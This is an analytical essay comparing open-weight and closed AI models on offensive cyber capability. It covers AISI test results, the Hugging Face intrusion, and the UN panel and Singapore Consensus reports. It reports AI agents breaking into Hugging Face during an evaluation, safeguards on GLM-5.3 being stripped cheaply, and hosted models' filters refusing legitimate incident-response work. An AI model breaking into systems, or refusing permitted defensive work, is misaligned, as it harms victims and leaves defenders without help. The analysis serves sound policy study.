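The second kind of test is a simulated company network that the model has to get through. The main one, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI estimates a human expert would need roughly 20 hours.

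| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model at a similar level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

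AISI concludes that open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months. In its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

The new figure fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking. The gap has plausibly narrowed since 2025, but this is not certain because the two ranges overlap, each depends on a few models, and AISI has not published the earlier tests in detail.

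AISI puts less weight on the network results because it has fewer tests of that kind. When a model got stuck, the testers could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill or had lost track of a long task. The network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that did well there might not get far in a well-protected company's network. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. The models' safeguards barely hindered the testers.

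The open models were also cheaper. A full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. For the price of one Claude run, an attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times, though repetition may not help with a step the model cannot do at all.

The institute warns that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn" from these results. Open models' lag of 4 to 7 months in hacking may not hold in biology, because developers work hard to make their models good at programming, which helps with hacking, and may put much less effort into laboratory knowledge. AISI also declined to predict whether open models would soon match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that had made unusually large advances in April 2026.

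### How long defenders have

AISI describes the gap as time to prepare. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and GLM-5.2 followed in June. During those four months, a software company could use Opus 4.6 to search its own code for flaws, while a criminal doing the same had to get past Anthropic's safeguards and might lose the account. From June, the criminal could do much the same work with GLM-5.2 on an unmonitored private computer.

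Four months is not long, because after a flaw is found, someone must still write a fix and users must install it. Suppose that a restricted model appears on 1 January and an equally capable open one on 1 June. A software company with access to the restricted model from 1 January needs two months to find a flaw and write a fix. A hospital that uses the software needs three more months to test and install the fix, and finishes just in time. If the company does not get access until 1 April, the hospital is exposed from June to September. As a real example of such delays, the 2025 Report notes that many systems remained exposed to a flaw called Heartbleed for weeks after a fix was available.

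The value of the head start therefore depends on who gets the restricted model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reproduces a summary of a study of 13 of them, all large American firms. The number of flaws these firms disclosed rose by about 120 percent relative to Chinese technology firms, which could not use the model, but by only about 40 percent relative to other large non-Chinese firms. The comparison is not a fair experiment, because Anthropic chose the participants. It suggests that some defenders use the time well, though firms of that size probably needed the help least.

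Z.ai released the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, in August, about four months after Mythos Preview. According to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*, Anthropic tested how often each model could fully exploit known flaws. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview had 56 successes. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 percent of tasks and Mythos Preview on 6 percent, while Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 succeeded on none. Anthropic also weakened GLM-5.3's refusals with about $4,400 of computing and found little loss of ability.

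Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in showing that open ones are dangerous. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had also rated GLM-5.3's cyber abilities very high for an open-weight model. On these measures, at least, the time to prepare was about four months, even after one of the largest advances AISI had seen.

Tests of longer operations are more reassuring. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security research firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but it was still behind the leading models. The Decoder describes a joint test by AISI and CAISI in which Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading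 American models by a wide margin. In a test by the evaluation company Vals, which Mediafax also describes, a restricted OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives in the harder of two simulated attacks, and a DeepSeek model met 21. Open models seem to catch up sooner on separate skills than on whole attacks, as AISI also found.

The gap could widen again if developers stop publishing their best models. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' offensive abilities. China's commerce ministry had proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. Reducing a model's offensive abilities will protect people only if fine-tuning cannot restore them.

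### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The best-documented case of an open-weight model helping defenders comes from July 2026, when AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's computer systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff first tried to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events using leading models through commercial interfaces. The providers' safety filters blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

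The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and did in hours what would usually take days. None of the attackers' data or the passwords and keys in the log left the company. Fortune (2026) later identified the models that had refused much of the work as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it had a reason to publicise this, but its conclusion is modest. It advises other companies to have a capable model ready to run on their own computers before an attack and adds that this "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

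Developers of closed models could solve part of the problem by approving security teams in advance, as some already do for sensitive products. But a small firm may not have applied before it is attacked, and even an approved team would have to send its logs to another company.

The models that attacked Hugging Face were closed and still under their developer's control, so the intrusion is not evidence against open-weight models. It could be mistaken for open-weight misuse because an open-weight model appears in accounts of the incident and Hugging Face did not at first know what had attacked it. The company's statement of 16 July considers both a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed and an open-weight model. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the incident had arisen during an evaluation of its own models. Fortune quotes OpenAI as saying that "a combination of OpenAI models"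 was responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released. The incident doesn't show that open-weight models are safe, and GLM-5.2 also did well on AISI's offensive tasks.

Other defenders have chosen open models. The security company Tenzai used an open model from Z.ai to win a three-month contest to find flaws in the live networks of banks, airlines and government agencies, according to Metz's *A hacking competition shows the power of China’s approach to AI*. In July more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Their letter, quoted in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, said that defenders "need access to models with comparable capabilities" to those of attackers. Many signatories presumably have a financial interest, but the argument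 has support in the 2025 Report, where Bengio warned that AI could favour attackers if they had the best models and some defenders did not, and named hospitals and small firms as the likely losers.

Cheap open models might help such organisations find their weaknesses. They help less with the other problem Bengio described, that hospitals and power companies are slow to install fixes because they have to test them first. A criminal with the same model doesn't have to do that testing. Open weights may therefore help a well-staffed defender like Hugging Face more than a hospital with two technicians.

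### Attacks that nobody can trace

The cyber evidence supports the assessments' concern about open weights more strongly than the biological evidence does. Two governments' institutes have tested open models on work that resembles real cyberattacks, and attackers are known to use AI. Biology researchers mostly tested closed models and had to assume that open ones would help as much. The stronger evidence does not make cyberattacks a greater danger, since most kill nobody and defenders can repair a program much faster than they can stop an epidemic.

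The newer evidence also makes part of the analysis by Kapoor and colleagues outdated. In early 2024 they judged the marginal risk from models that search for software flaws to be low. One of their main reasons was that no one knew of a success with an open model. Researchers working with GLM-5.3 have since found several previously unknown flaws in a popular web browser, according to ITmedia. Their other main reason was that defenders had better tools and would keep investing in them. Defenders who can use the best closed models still have better tools, but their lead is only a few months.

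Nobody has measured how much harm attackers have done with open-weight models that they could not have done without them. Attackers can sometimes get similar help from a closed model. In November 2025, an AI developer reported an intrusion that involved a hosted model and in which AI did most of the work.

Researchers have no count of attacks that used open-weight models. The most direct claim comes from the security company CrowdStrike, which found, according to Ding and Anderson, that hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. This is open-weight misuse on a considerable scale if the hackers ran their own copies, but they may have used the access that DeepSeek sells over the internet. The number of countries also does not show what the model contributed to the attacks.

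Some attackers use models that belong to other people, which makes tracing harder still because identifying the model would lead an investigator to its owner rather than the attacker. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, describes an AI agent that takes over models left exposed on the internet and uses them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency.

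General trends do not settle the question either. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls arguing that little had visibly changed in the month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3, and that the world would have coped if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April. A wave of reports of critical software flaws followed, which some people called "Black October". Lambert largely stands by the argument but admits to being nervous about it. The wave is hard to interpret because reported flaws also increase when defenders search harder, and the increase does not show which models anyone used.

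Hugging Face had a log of 17,000 events but could not tell whether the model behind them was open or closed. The answer came from OpenAI, which was running the agents. If the model had been downloaded, no developer could have supplied that answer. Police can sometimes find a downloaded model on a suspect's computer, and security companies could state in their reports whether attackers ran their own copy of a model. Until many more companies do so, investigators will trace few attacks to open-weight models, even if such attacks are common.

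## July 2026: the United Nations panel and the Singapore Consensus

Two more expert groups published assessments that deal with open weights in July 2026. One wrote for United Nations member states, and the other for AI safety researchers and funders. Bengio helped lead both. Neither group decided whether developers should publish the weights of their most capable models, but both discussed power and independence more openly than the 2026 Report did.

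### Who sits on the United Nations panel

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) is the first work of a panel that the General Assembly set up in 2025. In February 2026, the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members to three-year terms. They come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair the panel.

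Governments nominate the advisers to the International AI Safety Report, but the UN panel's experts serve as individuals and have promised to take no instructions from any government. The panel's two American members therefore do not speak for the United States.

The panel must summarise research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI every year, excluding military uses. Like Bengio's other series, the International AI Safety Report, its reports may inform policy but not prescribe it.

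The panel's members first met in March. The United Nations released their report on 1 July and expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027. The members broadly agreed with the text, but none had to endorse every point.

### What the panel wrote about open models

Open models take up roughly two of the report's nearly sixty pages, in a one-page box, a small table and a handful of sentences elsewhere.

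In the table, the United Nations panel compares four kinds of release, from proprietary models to fully open development. It rates the developer's ability to limit misuse as "maximum but currently insufficient" for proprietary models and "almost none" for the other three. These ratings are about right for the period after release, but a developer can still filter the training data beforehand or decide not to publish the model.

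The panel's most distinctive point is that open-weight models can give countries a "sovereignty advantage". A country that runs such a model on its own computers can keep sensitive data at home, and the company that made the model cannot cut off access. The panel also warns that safeguards can be removed and misuse can go unmonitored. A health ministry that fears losing a foreign supplier would want a model that cannot be withdrawn, but that permanence also worries biosecurity officials.

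Countries also need chips to run open-weight models independently. Zhang (2026), in *特稿丨开放权重模型升温 全球协同治理提速*, reports that Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, more than any other open-weight model at the time. At two bytes each, they take up 5.6 terabytes, about seven times as much as those of Llama 3.1 405B. According to the UN panel, the United States had 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China had 15 percent. A ministry in another country could download Kimi K3 but might have to rent foreign computers to run it, and the owner of those computers could cut off its access.

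The box lists further benefits. Outsiders can audit an open model, which may help the public trust it, and sharing models reduces the total environmental impact of AI. Developers in poorer countries can adapt a model to local conditions, for example to predict crop yields or read medical scans. The panel writes that open weights have already made such work possible, but it cites two articles from 2023, which are weak support for such a broad claim.

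Models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training text, and safeguards designed elsewhere may miss local crimes, such as mobile payment fraud in East Africa. A company in Nairobi that fine-tunes an open model has to check for these problems itself. The panel therefore calls for a large effort to help local communities adapt and assess models safely.

### The panel's evidence of harm

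In the box, the first risk the United Nations panel raises is that nobody can withdraw a published model. It gives the automated production of sophisticated malware as an example of what may follow. For this it cites the 2026 Report and Anthropic's account of a spying campaign that used AI, but the attackers in that campaign used a hosted model. Elsewhere the panel warns that open models may reach abilities that could threaten national infrastructure. It cites two sources there, from Anthropic and Mozilla, but both are about Claude Mythos Preview, which is also closed. Sources about closed models indicate what open models may soon be able to do, but they don't document harm from an open model.

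Two shorter passages cover harms that don't require a leading model. Offenders can fine-tune open models on child sexual abuse material. In research on political persuasion, fine-tuning made small open models as persuasive as the leading ones. The panel concludes that "virtually anyone" could now run an influence campaign at scale. That is slightly overstated, because a campaign also has to get people to talk to the chatbot. Still, the finding casts some doubt on the idea in the 2026 Report that some models are "not capable enough to be dangerous".

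The panel wrote far more about the concentration of AI in a few countries and companies than about openness. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13, so the two countries accounted for 88 percent. Private companies made 91 percent. The three largest providers of models through APIs have more than 60 percent of that market. The panel fears that such companies could charge high prices and escape democratic control.

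The panel names open models from France, the United Arab Emirates, Russia, India, Japan and South Korea, but it does not assess whether open release makes the market for leading models less concentrated. That question was the key evidence gap in the 2025 Report, and it remains unanswered.

### What the Singapore Consensus is a consensus about

The other document is the second edition of the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), which came out of a conference in Singapore on 18 and 19 May. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba and ByteDance. The contributor list does not include DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai, three of the companies whose open models matter most.

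The participants agreed on which technical problems researchers should work on, but they did not all agree on which should come first, and they left out policy research. The Consensus is therefore not evidence that scientists agree on whether a particular model should be released.

The first edition, from 2025, had three parts: assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling systems in use. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues added a fourth part on societal resilience, because growing misuse had shown that prevention was not enough. They also named the safety of open-weight models as one of three subjects that the past year had made critical. The two changes are related, because much of the part on controlling systems in use does not apply to a downloaded model, and society has to cope with any harm that the safeguards in the weights do not prevent.

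The paper puts open models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability measured. This range is wide enough to include nearly every estimate from 2025 and 2026. Section 2.2.5, on open-weight models, shortens it to "only several months".

### Stronger warnings than the UN's

The Consensus makes some claims that are bolder than any in the UN panel's text. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies can no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse from their closed models, and that other developers are about to publish the weights of similarly capable models. They add that a major AI-assisted biological attack "may be possible within months or years".

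The Singapore Consensus cites no study for that forecast, and the period it gives is so vague that the forecast would be hard to disprove. The forecast also relies on company tests that had only failed to rule out a danger. In the same month, the UN panel wrote that AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs, but it listed the actual extent of the risk among the things science does not yet understand. Because Bengio helped lead both groups, this difference is a reason not to treat the forecast as the settled view of either.

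The forecast about hacking looks more accurate. The Singapore Consensus predicted that abilities like those of Mythos Preview would spread within months, partly through open models. GLM-5.3, released in August, came close to those abilities in one of Anthropic's tests.

The Singapore Consensus reports that realistic AI videos of child sexual abuse increased by more than 26,000 percent, or at least 261-fold, between 2024 and 2025. This estimate comes from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that looks for such material online. According to the United Nations panel, the charity assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated abuse images and videos in 2025. If the two figures count in the same way, there can hardly have been more than about 30 such videos in 2024. The growth is alarming, but the percentage is so large mostly because there were so few videos in 2024. Neither the panel nor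 the Singapore Consensus reports how many of the videos came from open models.

### Too dangerous to open, or too powerful to close

Section 2.2.5 lists three benefits of open weights: they spread power, reduce the world's dependence on any single system, and make safety research easier. The drawbacks are that people can modify the models as they like, use them unobserved, and keep sharing them indefinitely.

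Bengio and colleagues then distinguish models by the risks of publishing their weights or keeping them closed. Publishing the weights of some models might allow serious misuse, even with safeguards. Keeping others closed might hold back open science or give a few people a great deal of power. Still others might be very dangerous either way.

This is fairer to openness than the 2026 Report, which hardly mentions the dangers of keeping a model closed. The paragraph is also rather abstract, with no example of any of the three kinds, and it relies on a single paper, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, whose first author, Stephen Casper, is also a lead writer of the Consensus.

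The hardest case is a model that belongs to the first two kinds at once, such as one that could do the work of a good research laboratory. A terrorist group could use it to design a virus if its weights were public, but if one company kept it, that company might get far ahead of every competitor and perhaps some governments. The developer could seek a compromise, such as giving access to approved users in many countries, but the Singapore Consensus does not discuss how to choose among these options.

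### An "area of mutual interest"

The Singapore Consensus calls the risks of open-weight models an "area of mutual interest", meaning work on which competitors can cooperate with little to lose. It gives the example of Boeing and Airbus, which share safety information although they compete for orders. It argues that open-weight models qualify because they cross borders, nobody can monitor their misuse, and no single developer can control them.

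These reasons show that countries share an interest in the outcome, but not that cooperation has few drawbacks, which the definition also requires. Some of the work meets that requirement. A filter that removes instructions for biological weapons from training data is easy to share, and no honest developer wants those instructions. Other work fits less well. Researchers must train a model to do harm in order to find out how dangerous it could become, and a detailed account of the method would also help an attacker. A rule against publishing the most capable models would be far more costly for companies that give their models away than for companies that sell access.

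### What researchers should do

In section 2.2.5, Bengio and colleagues ask only for research. They want to know which abilities a developer can keep out of a model by filtering its training data, and how to do this at scale. They also want unlearning methods that survive further training, and better ways to test a model after someone has deliberately retrained it to cause harm.

Other sections add ways to trace models and to limit damage. For instance, a developer can train a model to give a fixed answer to a secret prompt. If an anonymous app gives that answer, the developer can recognise its model without seeing the weights. People can get around such marks, but the writers compare them to fingerprints, which the police still find useful even though criminals can avoid leaving them. To limit damage, the writers suggest that companies selling made-to-order DNA should screen their orders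 and that software makers should find faster ways to distribute fixes. These measures work whether an attacker used an open model, a closed one or none.

The Singapore Consensus acknowledges the limits of research, noting that experts had known for years how to prevent some recent incidents but companies had too little reason to act. It asks policymakers to seek more transparency and reporting from the leading developers. For open-weight models, this would help mostly before release.

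### Three texts side by side

| Question | 2026 Report | UN panel | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a benefit? | Research, adaptation, scrutiny, private data, a part for poorer regions | Adaptation, data kept in the country, access nobody can revoke, outside audits | Power in more hands, fewer single points of failure, safety research |
| Which risk comes first? | A release is permanent | A release is permanent (in the box); people can remove safeguards (in the main text) | People can alter the model as they like |
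| Is marginal risk the measure? | "One approach" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned in section 2.2.5 |
| Who should do what? | Developers should evaluate risks before release | Developers should test before release, and international bodies should coordinate standards | Researchers should improve filtering, unlearning, testing and tracing |

The mandates explain much of this. The UN panel answers to every member state, and most of them have no leading AI company, so its members naturally value independence from foreign suppliers. The Singapore Consensus sets an agenda for technical research, so it stresses safety research as a benefit and makes few requests of developers. The 2026 Report narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier and includes little about power.

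The 2025 Report presented marginal risk as a matter of consensus, but neither of the two newest texts includes it. Their mandates only partly explain the omission. Marginal risk helps people decide whether to release a model, so a research agenda like the Singapore Consensus can leave it out. But the United Nations panel writes for governments that may face that decision. It cites the paper in which Kapoor and colleagues set out their framework, though only to support the point that developers cannot monitor open models. The panel may have lacked space to discuss marginal risk.

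### The same people

The three texts agree that open weights bring real benefits, that nobody can recall weights once they are published, and that developers should test models before publishing them. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the groups overlap. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the Singapore steering committee. Sören Mindermann, a lead writer of the Consensus, was Bengio's scientific adviser for the 2026 Report. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, helped to write both the Report and the Consensus, and Leslie Teo of AI Singapore is on the UN panel and contributed to the Consensus.

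The three assessments also draw on one another's work. The Singapore Consensus builds its agenda from research proposals in the International AI Safety Report and describes itself as a complement to it. The UN panel cites the 2026 Report several times, including in its box on open models. If Bengio's team misjudged the evidence on some point, the other two groups could easily have repeated the mistake.

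The later *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI and Z.ai, treats the three as separate sources and describes all of them as emphasising how urgent the risks of open weights are. This slightly overstates the UN panel's view, since its members called the safety gap between open and closed models "important to address" and gave it one paragraph. Two of the framework's contributors had also worked on the Consensus, Brian Tse on its steering committee and Oskar Galeev as a lead writer. But Z.ai itself publishes some of the most capable open-weight models, so its agreement that they need special precautions is more informative than another statement from the same circle of scientists would be.
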